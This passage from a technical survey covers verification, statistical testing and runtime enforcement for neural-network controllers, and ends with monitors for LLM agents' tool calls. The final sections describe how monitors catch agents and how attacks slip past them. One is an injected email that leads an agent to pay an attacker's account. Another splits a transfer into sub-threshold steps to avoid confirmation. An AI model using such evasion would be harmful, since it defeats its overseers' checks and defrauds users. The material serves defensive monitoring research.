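The crosswind example also shows how a rule for one component can keep a whole system safe. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) generalize this idea into a method called VerSAILLE. One of their examples is a cruise control that must never let its car hit the one in front, however long the journey.

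The method starts from a control envelope, which specifies the accelerations allowed in each situation. In a simplified version, let $p$ be the distance to the car in front, $v$ the speed at which the gap is closing and $B$ the strongest braking. If the controller chooses an acceleration $a$ and acts again after at most $T$ seconds, it must leave enough room to brake afterwards:

$$p > vT + \tfrac12 aT^2 + \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}.$$

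The envelope always allows full braking. With $v = 10$ m/s, $B = 5$ m/s² and $T = 1$ s, holding the speed requires more than 20 metres, and accelerating at 2 m/s² requires more than 25.4 metres. At a distance of 22 metres, the envelope therefore allows holding the speed but not accelerating at 2 m/s².

Engineers then use a theorem prover to show that any controller staying within the envelope avoids a collision. The proof relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every allowed action preserves. Here the invariant is that the car still has room to stop. Because each step preserves it, the proof covers journeys of any length.

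The remaining task is to verify that the network chooses an allowed acceleration in every state that satisfies the invariant. Teuber and colleagues prove that if a sound verifier confirms this, the car controlled by the network has the same guarantee as the envelope. Most verifiers cannot handle the squared terms in the condition, so the tool built by Teuber and colleagues approximates these terms with straight lines and checks any apparent counterexample against the original formula.

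They applied the method to neural networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft is near. Each previous piece of advice has its own network, with 270 ReLUs. For encounters in which the other aircraft flies level, the tool proved two of the eight networks safe in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and the tool mapped between 5,259 and 49,428 regions of counterexamples in each. In one case, the advice changed from climb to descend, which led to a near-collision six seconds later.

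Even the two successful proofs don't cover the moments when the network advises that there is no conflict. When the researchers let the other aircraft climb or descend, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well. The guarantee for the cruise control assumes that the car in front keeps a constant speed, so it doesn't cover braking by that car. A runtime monitor can check whether such assumptions hold during use.

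### What aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers of machine-learned components for "learning assurance", which is evidence that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model is robust and performs well on new data. EASA's guidance separates checking the trained model from checking the version that runs on the aircraft's hardware. A proof about the trained model isn't enough, because converting the model to run on that hardware may change its arithmetic.

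In 2023, EASA and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace published a joint report, known as ForMuLA, on how formal methods could supply part of this evidence. Its case study was a neural network that estimates the remaining useful life of a mechanical bearing. One of the properties was monotonicity, which meant that stronger signs of damage must never increase the estimated life.

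## Statistical evidence when no proof is available

Someone who can only query a closed model, or whose network is too large for any verifier, can still run the model on many inputs and count violations. The count can support a chance constraint but cannot prove that a hard constraint holds.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose the lender draws applicants at random and compares each one's score with the score the same person would get at a higher income. Only the choice of applicants is random. Butler and Finelli treat ordinary software the same way in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). In their account, a program is either right or wrong on each input, and its failures look random because the inputs are random. If a random test reveals a violation with probability $p$, then $n$ independent tests reveal none with probability $(1-p)^n$.

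Now suppose that all $n$ tests pass. The 95% upper limit on $p$ is the value at which such a clean run would have had a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation holds because $\ln 0.05$ is about −3 and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. With 10,000 clean tests the limit is 0.03%, which allows up to 300 expected violations in a million decisions. Hoeffding's inequality, which the Seldonian test described earlier relies on, gives a limit of 1.2% for the same tests.

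The 95% confidence level describes the testing procedure. If the true violation rate were above the limit, fewer than 5% of such test runs would show no violations. The confidence level does not mean there is a 95% probability that this model's violation rate is below the limit.

As in the Seldonian test, the draws must be independent and come from the population on which the lender will use the model, and a retrained network must be tested on fresh applicants. If a supplier updates a closed model without notice, its users' earlier tests also no longer apply.

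A single violation in 10,000 tests would raise the 95% upper confidence limit on the violation rate only from 0.03% to about 0.05%, which a chance constraint might still allow. But it would show that the model does not satisfy the hard constraint, which allows no violations.

### Why testing cannot show very low failure rates

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed $10^{-9}$. A system that just meets this requirement runs for about $10^{10}$ hours on average before it fails. Testers would wait an average of 1.14 million years for the first failure if they ran one copy, and 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once. By the zero-failure bound, showing with 95% confidence that the system meets the requirement takes about $3 \times 10^{10}$ hours of testing without a failure.

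They also examined two apparent shortcuts. The first, reliability growth modeling, extrapolates from the improvement after each bug fix. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. A system that handles ten inputs a second would need a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-15}$. The fitted trend reaches that level after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

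The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two fail together about three times in a trillion. But nobody can test for independence at such low failure rates, and it did not hold when tested at higher ones. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence predicts. There is even less reason to expect neural networks trained on the same records to fail independently.

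Systems that make decisions rarely but are quick to test are an exception. With one input a month and a tenth of a second per test, the 1.14 million years shrink to 16 days. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use because their subject was real-time control, but a credit model fits the exception quite well. A computer that compared 100,000 pairs of scores a second could run three billion tests, enough for a limit of one in a billion, in about eight hours. It could also check every result automatically, which is impossible when a person has to decide whether each answer is right. But the lender doesn't have three billion real applicants, so it would have to simulate them, and the limit would then apply to the simulated population.

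Safety engineers have long accepted that statistical testing can support only limited claims of reliability. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood describes the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically as "relatively modest".

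### Conformal prediction

The safety margin for reactor designs described earlier used the 181st smallest of 200 error ratios to get a reliability of 90%. The reason is a simple argument about ranks. If a new design comes from the same source as the 200, its ratio is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the combined ranking, so it is no larger than the 181st with probability at least 181/201, or just over 90%. In general, with $m$ calibration values and a tolerated error of $\varepsilon$, conformal prediction uses the value with rank

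$$\ell = \lceil (m+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil .$$

The argument holds for any model and any shape of distribution, provided that the calibration values and the new value are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely.

The 90% is an average over all the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this from a two-level guarantee, which states both a coverage and the confidence that the calibration set actually drawn achieves it. With 200 independent values and the 181st as the threshold, the confidence that the threshold covers at least 90% of new cases is only a little over one half.

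A higher rank gives more confidence. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025) calculate this confidence from the beta distribution in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*. If the threshold is the largest of the $m$ values, their formula reduces to $1-(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is the zero-failure bound again.

Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, apply this to networks that are too large for a sound analysis. NNV is an open-source verifier that normally computes a set containing every output the network can produce on the permitted inputs. In its probabilistic mode it works as follows:

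1. It tries random permitted inputs in case one of them breaks the rule.
2. It trains a simpler surrogate to imitate the network on the permitted inputs, and computes a set containing all of the surrogate's outputs.
3. It runs both models on fresh random inputs and uses conformal prediction to bound the difference between them.
4. It enlarges the surrogate's output set by that bound and checks whether the result overlaps the forbidden outputs.

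Tumlin and colleagues tested NNV on three of the 72 problems in a competition benchmark for TinyYOLO, a small object detector. Each colour value in an image could change by up to 1/255. NNV reported that all three rules held, with 99.9% coverage at 99.9% confidence, and took about two minutes per problem. Each problem used 9,230 calibration inputs, the fewest for which the second-largest error gives that coverage and confidence.

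The exchangeability assumption holds here because NNV draws all the inputs itself. The weakness is that the guarantee covers random noise around one photograph, and an attacker does not choose noise at random. Even with random noise, up to one noisy image in a thousand may still break the rule. Tumlin and colleagues state that the enlarged set may omit some outputs, but the tool reports "UNSAT", meaning that the rule holds, in both its sound and its probabilistic mode. A reader therefore has to find out which mode produced the answer.

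For a single rule, the method also shows no more than plain testing. If the model satisfies the rule on all of 6,905 random inputs, testing gives the same 99.9% figure at the same confidence. The advantage of an output set is that the developer can check many rules against it or use it in further analysis.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Hashemi and colleagues trace to a 2019 paper by Cohen and others, replaces a classifier's single prediction with a vote. The program makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, runs the network on all of them and returns the most common class. Two similar inputs produce largely overlapping distributions of noisy copies, so the vote cannot change suddenly between them, however erratic the network is.

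Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$ in every coordinate, and the network gives the winning class for a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies, where $p$ is more than half. The vote then stays the same for every input closer than

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The worst case is a network that switches class at a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance $r$, a share $\Phi(r/\sigma)$ of the copies falls on the near side, and the input has to move the whole distance before that share drops to one half.

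The program estimates $p$ by sampling. If 10,000 noisy copies all get the same class, the zero-failure bound gives $p \ge 0.9997$ with 95% confidence. With $\sigma = 0.25$ and colour values between 0 and 1, $r$ is then about 0.86. This allows every value in a 52 by 52 pixel colour image to change at once by about 2.4 steps out of 255. Even if a million copies all got the same class, $r$ would rise only to 1.13.

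This method assumes that the noise is normal and independent from copy to copy, which the developer controls. It assumes nothing about which images the system will receive, and it covers every change smaller than $r$, including an attacker's. The 95% refers only to the sampling of the noise. The guarantee applies to the vote, not to the original network, so the deployed system must run the network many times for each decision, and the noise can make it less accurate.

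Smoothing also works less well for networks that label every pixel. If each of 1,000 pixels has a guarantee with 99.9% confidence, the possible errors add up to 100%, so there is no guaranteed confidence that all the pixel guarantees hold together. Hashemi and colleagues use conformal prediction for such networks. Because a small surrogate is hard to train on large images, they use the original network as the surrogate and add a block that clips its output to a region around sampled outputs.

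### Searching for counterexamples

Random tests often miss rare violations. Suppose the lender's score falls when income rises, but only for applicants who have incomes between 41,000 and 42,000 before the rise, debts between 10,000 and 11,000, and exactly three missed payments. If inputs are drawn uniformly from the specification's ranges, one test in 1.3 million would reveal the violation, and a set of 10,000 tests would miss it more than 99% of the time.

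A directed search uses earlier results to choose the next input. Projected gradient descent, a common method, starts from a permitted input, moves in the direction that brings the output closest to a violation, and returns to the permitted set whenever it leaves. This method needs the network's gradients, but others need only to query the network.

If the search finds a counterexample, the hard constraint does not hold, and anyone can confirm this by running the model on that input. A failed search provides no equivalent of the zero-failure bound. The inputs it tried were not independent draws from any population, so their number doesn't limit the rate of violations. For instance, strong searches missed all the counterexamples hidden in SoundnessBench. In the lender's example, if the score looks perfectly regular everywhere outside the small faulty region, nothing guides the search toward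 that region.

Searches for counterexamples still do well in practice. Ladner and colleagues included a deliberately simple tool, SuperSimple, in the 2026 verification competition. It runs projected gradient descent, then a relatively quick bounding method. It found 1,007 counterexamples, about 85% as many as the winning verifier, but only 544 proofs, or 27% as many. A failed search by a good tool is therefore some reason to think that a rule holds, but nobody can quantify how strong that evidence is.

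SobolBox, another entrant, goes further and reports that the rule holds if its search finds no violation. It spreads sample points evenly over the permitted inputs, refines the most extreme outputs, and checks whether these stay within the limit. Its description calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers counted 559 solved problems and two incorrect results, but SobolBox did not enter the SoundnessBench category, where this approach would be most likely to fail.

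Marzari (2026), in *Advanced Neural Networks Verification for Safe and Explainable Intelligent Systems*, gives an example of a fault that good average performance can hide. A robot had learned to reach a target and generally succeeded. A verifier found a combination of sensor readings for which the robot alternated between the same moves forever. Adding an obstacle changed the readings and ended the loop.

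### When the inputs change

A model that breaks the income rule for one applicant in 10,000 has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 random tests. Suppose it passes, and a recession then raises the share of such applicants to 2%. The model now breaks the rule for 4,000 of the year's 200,000 applicants, although the limit calculated from the tests was 60. The model is the same and the calculation was correct, but the tests were drawn from the applicant population before the recession.

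The effect of a shift is easy to bound if its size is known. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026) proves that a shift of $\rho$ by this measure lowers a guaranteed coverage of $1-\alpha$ to $1-\alpha-\rho$. For the same reason, $\rho$ is added to the zero-failure limit. A shift of 1% raises a limit of 300 violations per million to 10,300, so for strict rules, uncertainty about the population soon matters more than the number of tests.

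If the developer knows how the population has changed, weighting can correct for it. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (2026) describes weighted conformal prediction, a 2019 method that weights each calibration case by the ratio of its new probability to its old one. If applicants with large debts go from 10% of the population to 30%, each of their calibration cases gets a weight of three. The method requires that the distribution of outcomes for a given input stay the same. This holds for the income rule, because whether a fixed model breaks the rule depends only on the inputs. But the developer has to know or estimate the ratio, and weighting cannot correct for kinds of applicants that were missing from the old data.

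Other recent methods replace the exact ratio with weaker information:

- Long and colleagues widen the threshold to cover every distribution within a stated distance of the calibration data. One of their distances, Lévy–Prokhorov, allows all values to move slightly and a few to change completely. The user has to supply the distance.
- Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, calibrate on new data without known answers, using labels derived from the classifier's own predictions. They assume a bounded shift, and the method gives larger prediction sets.
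- *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) addresses shifts that are not known beforehand.

For the income rule, the lender has the simpler option of repeating the tests on each month's applicants, because each check needs only two scores and no knowledge of who later defaults. If a month's tests find no violations, that is still evidence only about the population those applicants came from.

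## Monitoring and enforcing constraints at run time

A lender that tests its model every month finds a violation only after some applicants have received the wrong score. A runtime component checks each case as it arrives, so it can act before the output takes effect. It also works without assumptions about who is likely to apply.

### Monitors, shields and the Simplex design

A monitor only reports violations, while a shield corrects the output and lets the model make the next decision. The Simplex design, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), switches control from the model to a simple controller that engineers have verified. According to Crenshaw (2008), it combines two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other. *Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of University of Illinois lecture slides based on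 Sha's, lists the design's parts as a complex subsystem that performs well, a simple and highly reliable fallback, and a safety check that switches between them.

For example, suppose a company has a fast sorting program that nobody has verified. A checker tests whether the program's result is in order and contains the same numbers as the original list. If the check fails, or the program takes too long, a slow but verified program sorts the original list instead. The company always gets a correct list, even if the fast program is a neural network. Engineers only have to verify the checker, the switch and the slow program, and make sure the fast program cannot interfere with them.

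The same argument applies to an opaque learned controller. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), which introduced shielding for learned controllers, notes that a shield depends only on the inputs and outputs it observes, the specification and a model of the environment. The proof does not depend on the network's weights, so retraining the network does not invalidate it. Aerospace engineers call such designs runtime assurance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) treats the controller as a black box that could be a neural network or a human pilot, and describes runtime assurance as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers until engineers can prove properties of neural networks.

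A safety monitor needs reliable information. If a car's neural network fails to detect a pedestrian and the monitor relies on that network's list of obstacles, the monitor will not detect the danger either. A separate sensor such as radar can solve this problem for distances, but not for every property that people care about.

### A car that needs 90 metres to stop

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 30 m/s, and full braking slows it by 6 m/s². It needs $30^2/(2 \times 6) = 75$ metres to stop. If half a second passes between the monitor's decision and the start of braking, the car travels another 15 metres. With $v$ for speed, $t$ for the delay and $b$ for the braking rate, the monitor must act at a distance of

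$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b} = 15 + 75 = 90 \text{ metres.}$$

The constraint is that the car must not hit the obstacle. To prevent a collision, the monitor must intervene by the time the car is 90 metres away, even though the car has not yet violated the constraint. If the monitor intervenes at 60 metres instead, the brakes engage at 45 metres and the car hits the obstacle at about 19 m/s.

A real monitor needs a larger margin. If it checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel 3 metres between checks. If the sensor can also overstate the distance by 2 metres, the monitor must act at a reading of 95 metres. On a wet road, where the brakes might slow the car at only 3 m/s², the basic threshold rises from 90 to 165 metres. A monitor always set for a wet road is safer, but on a dry road it will brake 75 metres too early and intervene unnecessarily more often.

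### States from which a safe action always exists

The braking threshold separates states in which the car can still avoid the obstacle from those in which it cannot. More generally, a state is recoverable if some action satisfies the constraint and leads to another recoverable state. When there are finitely many states, a program can find the recoverable ones by starting with every state that satisfies the constraint. It then removes those from which every action leads to a violation or to a removed state, and repeats this until there are none left to remove.

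For example, a car moves along a track divided into cells, at a speed of 0 to 3 cells per step. At each step the controller can raise the speed by one, lower it by one or keep it, and the car then moves at the new speed. The car must not run off the end of the track.

1. The program removes speed 2 with no cells left, and speed 3 with zero or one cell left. Even braking would take the car off the track.
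2. It removes speed 3 with two cells left, because braking leads to speed 2 with no cells left.
3. It finds nothing more to remove.

A shield then permits only actions that lead to one of the remaining states. When the car is at speed 3 with five cells left, the shield blocks the controller from keeping that speed. The car would still be on the track after that step, with two cells left, but it could no longer stop in time.

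If the next state also depends on something outside the controller, such as another driver, the program counts an action as safe only if it is safe for every possible response. The computation grows quickly with the number of variables. Ten variables with 100 values each give $10^{20}$ states.

### Control barrier functions

For a system with continuous variables, engineers can describe a set of recoverable states with a formula instead of a list. A control barrier function $h(x)$ is zero or positive for states $x$ inside the set and negative outside it. From every state in the set, the controller must have an action that satisfies

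$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha\, h(x),$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The condition lets $h$ fall quickly when it is large, but only slowly as it nears zero. If the controller always obeys it, $h$ stays at or above $h(0)e^{-\alpha t}$ and so never becomes negative.

For the car, ignoring the half-second delay, let $d$ be the distance to the obstacle and take

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b},$$

the distance that would remain after full braking. If the controller chooses an acceleration $u$, the distance falls at rate $v$ and the speed changes at rate $u$, so $dh/dt = -v - vu/b$. The condition then becomes a limit on the acceleration:

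$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With a speed of 30 m/s, $b = 6$ and $\alpha = 1$ per second, the limits are as follows.

| Distance | Distance left after full braking | Highest allowed acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 120 m | 45 m | 3 m/s² |
| 105 m | 30 m | 0 |
| 100 m | 25 m | −1 m/s² |
| 75 m | 0 m | −6 m/s² |

Full braking keeps $h$ constant, so it satisfies the condition from every state in the set. The runtime component uses the network's acceleration if it is within the limit and otherwise uses the limit. This is a projection, like those in the output layers described earlier, but the limit comes from the equations of motion, so obeying it at every moment keeps the vehicle in the set for the whole journey.

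A basic Simplex switch would let the network drive freely until the last moment and then brake fully. The barrier function slows the car gradually, and a smaller $\alpha$ makes it start earlier. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the car must already brake at 3 m/s² when it is 105 metres away.

Finding a suitable $h$ is the difficult part. The distance alone would not work here, because its rate of change is $-v$, which the controller cannot alter instantly. The guarantee also depends on the true braking rate. Since a computer updates the acceleration at intervals, engineers need an extra margin to keep $h$ from becoming negative between updates.

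### Shielded reinforcement learning

A reinforcement learning controller learns by trial and error, so without protection it may violate the constraint many times before it learns not to. A shield can operate during training or only afterwards. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (2023) calls these pre-shielding and post-shielding. A controller trained without the shield has not learned to work with its corrections, so when a post-shield has several safe actions to choose from, its choice can affect how well the system performs.

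The 2017 study tested shielding in several tasks. The shielded controllers did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every task, and the shield improved learning in most of them. The main drawback was that the developer needed an approximate model of when each action is unsafe.

The 2023 study also trained controllers with penalties of 0, 10, 100 and 1,000 for each violation. Larger penalties made the controllers safer but did not guarantee safety, whereas statistical tests of the shields found no unsafe runs. The study trained and tested each controller ten times, with 1,000 runs per test. If none of 1,000 runs is unsafe, the zero-failure bound gives 99% confidence that at most 0.46% of runs are unsafe. The shields came from an approximation of the system's behaviour, so the tests provide statistical evidence of safety rather than proof.

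Some shields allow a small risk by design. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a tool that calculates the risk of every action in every state and blocks actions whose risk exceeds a chosen threshold. In a simulated grid where the controller could slip into lava, controllers shielded at thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 still committed a few violations, but they earned high rewards early in training. An unshielded controller also reached a reasonable reward but kept violating the constraint throughout training. In another task, the researchers set the threshold to zero and assumed the environment would respond in the worst possible way, which makes the rule a hard constraint within the model.

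### Automatic ground-collision avoidance in the F-16

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a runtime assurance system in regular use. When it predicts that a fighter aircraft will crash into the ground, it takes control and flies a recovery manoeuvre. The 2023 aerospace paper credits it with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since its introduction in 2014. Its maker, Lockheed Martin, says in *Auto GCAS* that more than 600 F-16s carried it before its planned extension to other aircraft, and that the pilot can override it. Auto GCAS contains no machine learning and supervises a human pilot, so its record supports the design but does not show how well the design would work when supervising a neural network.

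The F-16 also lets us compare warning with intervening. Before Auto GCAS, the aircraft had received six different warning systems, but an official quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine said the accident rate had not changed. A warning could not save an unconscious pilot. The systems also annoyed pilots by warning too early, so some ignored them or switched them off.

The designers therefore put unusual weight on avoiding false alarms. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* ranks preventing nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016) links test pilots' trust in the system to its avoidance of nuisance activations.

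The available figure for false alarms is anecdotal. A member of a test squadron told Fighter Sweep, a military aviation website, that the squadron had three unnecessary interventions in 1,000 flight hours. At that rate, a fleet flying 100,000 hours a year would have 300, far more than the one or two saves a year that the F-16 record implies. A test squadron's flying may not be typical, but even a good system can intervene unnecessarily much more often than it prevents a crash, because crashes are rare.

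A runtime assurance system around a neural network needs similar limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* (2022) lists requirements for such a system on an aircraft flying in formation. The system must intervene only when necessary, and its manoeuvres must not overload the aircraft or the pilot. If it fails, a human pilot takes over. The designers must also decide in advance what rates of missed dangers and false alarms to accept.

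### What a halting monitor can enforce

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it watches a program's steps and halts the program just before a violation. The monitor knows only the steps so far. It has no information about later steps or about what the program would have done with another input. A rule that it can enforce must therefore meet these conditions:

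- The rule judges each run by itself, without reference to other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, no later step can repair the violation.
- Every violation becomes visible after a finite number of steps.

A rule that meets all three conditions is a safety property, meaning it requires that a specified bad event never happens. Schneider showed that halting monitors can enforce only safety properties, though not all of them. He adds that replacing a forbidden step instead of halting makes no material difference, so the limit also applies to simple shields.

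One of his examples forbids a program from sending a message after it has read a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks every attempt to send in the second state. A rule that every customer must eventually get an answer is not a safety property, because the answer may still come no matter how long a customer has waited. The rule becomes a safety property if it sets a deadline of 30 days.

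Still, halting the program on day 30 does not produce an answer. Basin, Jugé and colleagues refine the theory in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can only observe the passage of time, or the car's forward motion once it is too late for the brakes to stop it. The car's monitor must therefore enforce a stricter rule that depends only on commands it can change.

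Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but Schneider warns that it may forbid harmless runs. In the extreme case, the monitor permits nothing. If the rule about files and messages is meant to keep secrets, it is too strict in this way, because it also blocks messages that have nothing to do with the file.

### Monotonicity and group fairness

Secrecy fails the requirement that a rule be checkable on each run separately. As Schneider explains, whether an output reveals a secret depends partly on what the output would have been if the secret had been different. The lender's income rule fails for the same reason, because it compares scores at two incomes and each run contains only one. Rerunning the model at other incomes tests the model using information that the original run doesn't contain.

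The lender could instead treat the whole sequence of decisions as one long run. Suppose an applicant with an income of 41,000 has received a score of 63, and a later applicant with an income of 42,000 and the same debt and arrears would receive 61. A shield that stores earlier scores can raise the second score to 63. Such a correction is always possible. If the recorded scores obey the rule so far, the highest score at lower incomes is no higher than the lowest score at higher incomes, so the shield can assign any score in that range.

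This protects only people who apply, and few of them will have exactly the same debt and arrears. The result also depends on the order of applications. If the applicant with 42,000 had come first and received 61, the shield would have lowered the other applicant's score from 63 to 61.

A monitor can check a group fairness rule, such as a limit of ten percentage points on the gap between men's and women's approval rates, by comparing the rates over the last 1,000 decisions. Rules about the order of events are often written in past-time temporal logic. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, notes that the plain form of this logic cannot naturally express a limit on a rate over a moving window because it has no arithmetic.

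The monitor's count is also only an estimate of how the model treats the two groups. With 500 men and 500 women in the window and approval rates near 50%, a model with a true gap of eight points would show a gap of more than ten points in roughly a quarter of windows. A shield that enforced the limit exactly would have to change the decision about one person because of the decisions made about others. For a rule about error rates, the monitor would also have to wait until it was clear who had defaulted.

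### Rules on AI agents' tool calls

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, such as programs that transfer money or delete files. Each call passes through ordinary software, which can check it before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language for such checks. A rule names an event that triggers it, the conditions to test and the response. In the paper's introductory example, a money transfer triggers the rule, which asks the user for confirmation if the recipient is not a family member. Other rules stop the agent or run a chosen action. A rule can also make the language model reconsider, which is the only response that leaves the decision to the opaque model.

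Wang and colleagues tested rules in three settings. In the first, an agent received 750 risky programming instructions and tried to run code in 422 cases. The rules flagged 333 of these programs, or 79%. In 58 of the unflagged cases, the agent had not written the risky code. Excluding these raises the share to 91%, which is consistent with the paper's claim of over 90%. The researchers themselves inspected the flagged programs and judged 58 of the 333 harmless, so about one flag in six was a false alarm.

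With the rules, a simulated household robot completed no hazardous tasks in ten categories. Without them, it completed as many as 79%, in the category of tasks that involved breaking or dropping things. The rules also lowered the share of safe tasks it completed from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight driving scenarios, the car obeyed the traffic rules in every run. Checking the conditions took between 1 and 3 milliseconds on average, compared with 10 to 25 seconds for a whole task, but asking the user adds however long the user takes to answer.

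People had written these rules from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results show that the language can express suitable rules, but not that developers will anticipate every risk. When OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, wrote rules from a few examples, its rules caught 87% of the risky code and prevented violations in five of the eight driving scenarios. One of its rules for the household robot banned all pouring, which would also stop the robot from watering a plant.

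Later systems add conditions on the order of events. *VIGIL* (2026) checks an agent's whole run so far and turns each decision into a single query to a logic solver. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) lets rules refer only to the results of earlier tool calls, because each call must be checked before it is made. Such software can track order more reliably than a language model. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) found that language models were very accurate at labelling individual statements about a run. But stating a rule about timing or order more precisely, or adding its logical formula, did not reliably help them judge whether a run obeyed it.

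### Harm spread over several permitted steps

A rule that checks one call at a time can miss harm that builds up over several calls. If transfers above 1,000 need confirmation, an agent can send 950 ten times without confirmation. A monitor that keeps a running total can prevent this if the total also covers transfers from the user's other conversations.

Sometimes the harmful call looks exactly like a legitimate one. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, compare two runs in which an agent reads an inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In one, it pays a supplier whose account appears in the transaction history. In the other, it pays an account that appears only in an email planted by an attacker. The last call alone does not distinguish them, but this rule does:

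$$\text{for every payee } p:\; \text{a transfer to } p \text{ requires that } p \text{ was already a known payee.}$$

Kekatos and colleagues wrote rules of this type in a temporal logic that can refer to data such as payees, and ran an existing monitor on recorded runs from several collections. They also tried five general rules, each requiring approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting something, transferring money or sending data externally. These five rules flagged 347 of the 483 attacks (71.8%) in STAC, a collection of attacks built from calls that look harmless individually. Two other monitors flagged the same attacks, which suggests that the monitoring software worked correctly.

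The table shows the trade-off between detection and false alarms on two other collections. AgentDojo contains attacks hidden in material that an agent reads, and R-Judge contains safe and unsafe agent records from many fields. The AgentDojo figures count only attacks that succeeded.

| Collection and rules | Attacks or unsafe records flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, five general rules | 70.1% | 29.3% |
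| AgentDojo banking tasks, five general rules | 97.4% | 79.2% |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, any transfer | 79.2% | 44.0% |
| AgentDojo banking tasks, transfer to an unknown payee | 70.0% | 24.0% |
| R-Judge, five general rules | 23.6% | 16.3% |

A false-alarm rate of 29.3% is too high for automatic blocking, and Kekatos and colleagues suggest using the general rules to select runs for human review instead. The payee rule nearly halved the false alarms on banking tasks while missing few additional attacks. That comparison used only 25 harmless runs, but across 700 pooled from different models, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. Such a rule needs a history that an attacker cannot forge. The low figure for R-Judge reflects harms such as bad advice or leaked private information, which depend on what a text means and leave no clear pattern in the sequence of calls.

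The timing of the alarm matters as much for prevention here as in the braking example. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule flagged something before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, the first flag came at that call, which is still early enough if the monitor can block the call. These figures come from replaying recorded runs, so they don't show whether a blocked agent would give up or look for another sequence of permitted calls.

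The recorded runs also contained little information that the general rules could use to distinguish approved actions from unapproved ones. In AgentDojo, the user speaks only at the start and so cannot approve actions the agent proposes later. The rules therefore flagged every risky type of action. In τ-bench, a collection of customer-service conversations, the user gave explicit permission before the agent changed anything in 52.5% of the 1,980 recorded runs. The same rules could distinguish approved actions much better in those runs, but τ-bench contains no attacks, so it cannot be used to measure detection.

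## What checkability costs in accuracy

A shield lets the developer use the most accurate model available, however opaque it is. A proof about the model itself limits the developer to models that obey the rule and that a verifier can handle. The best of these may be less accurate than the model the developer would otherwise have chosen.

### The price of the rule and the price of checking

Let $F$ be the set of all models under consideration, $C$ the set of models that satisfy the rule, and $V$ the set of models that a verifier can check within the available time. If $E(S)$ is the lowest error of any model in a set $S$, the total cost is

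$$\underbrace{E(F \cap C) - E(F)}_{\text{price of the rule}} \;+\; \underbrace{E(F \cap C \cap V) - E(F \cap C)}_{\text{price of checking}} .$$

Neither price can be negative, because removing models from a set never improves the best one in it.

Suppose the lender's most accurate model has an error of 18%, the best model that obeys the income rule has 18.3%, and the best one that a verifier can also prove compliant within an hour has 19.1%. The rule then adds 0.3 percentage points of error, and requiring the proof adds another 0.8. If the 18% model already obeyed the rule, the rule would add no error, and the whole increase would come from the limits of the verifier.

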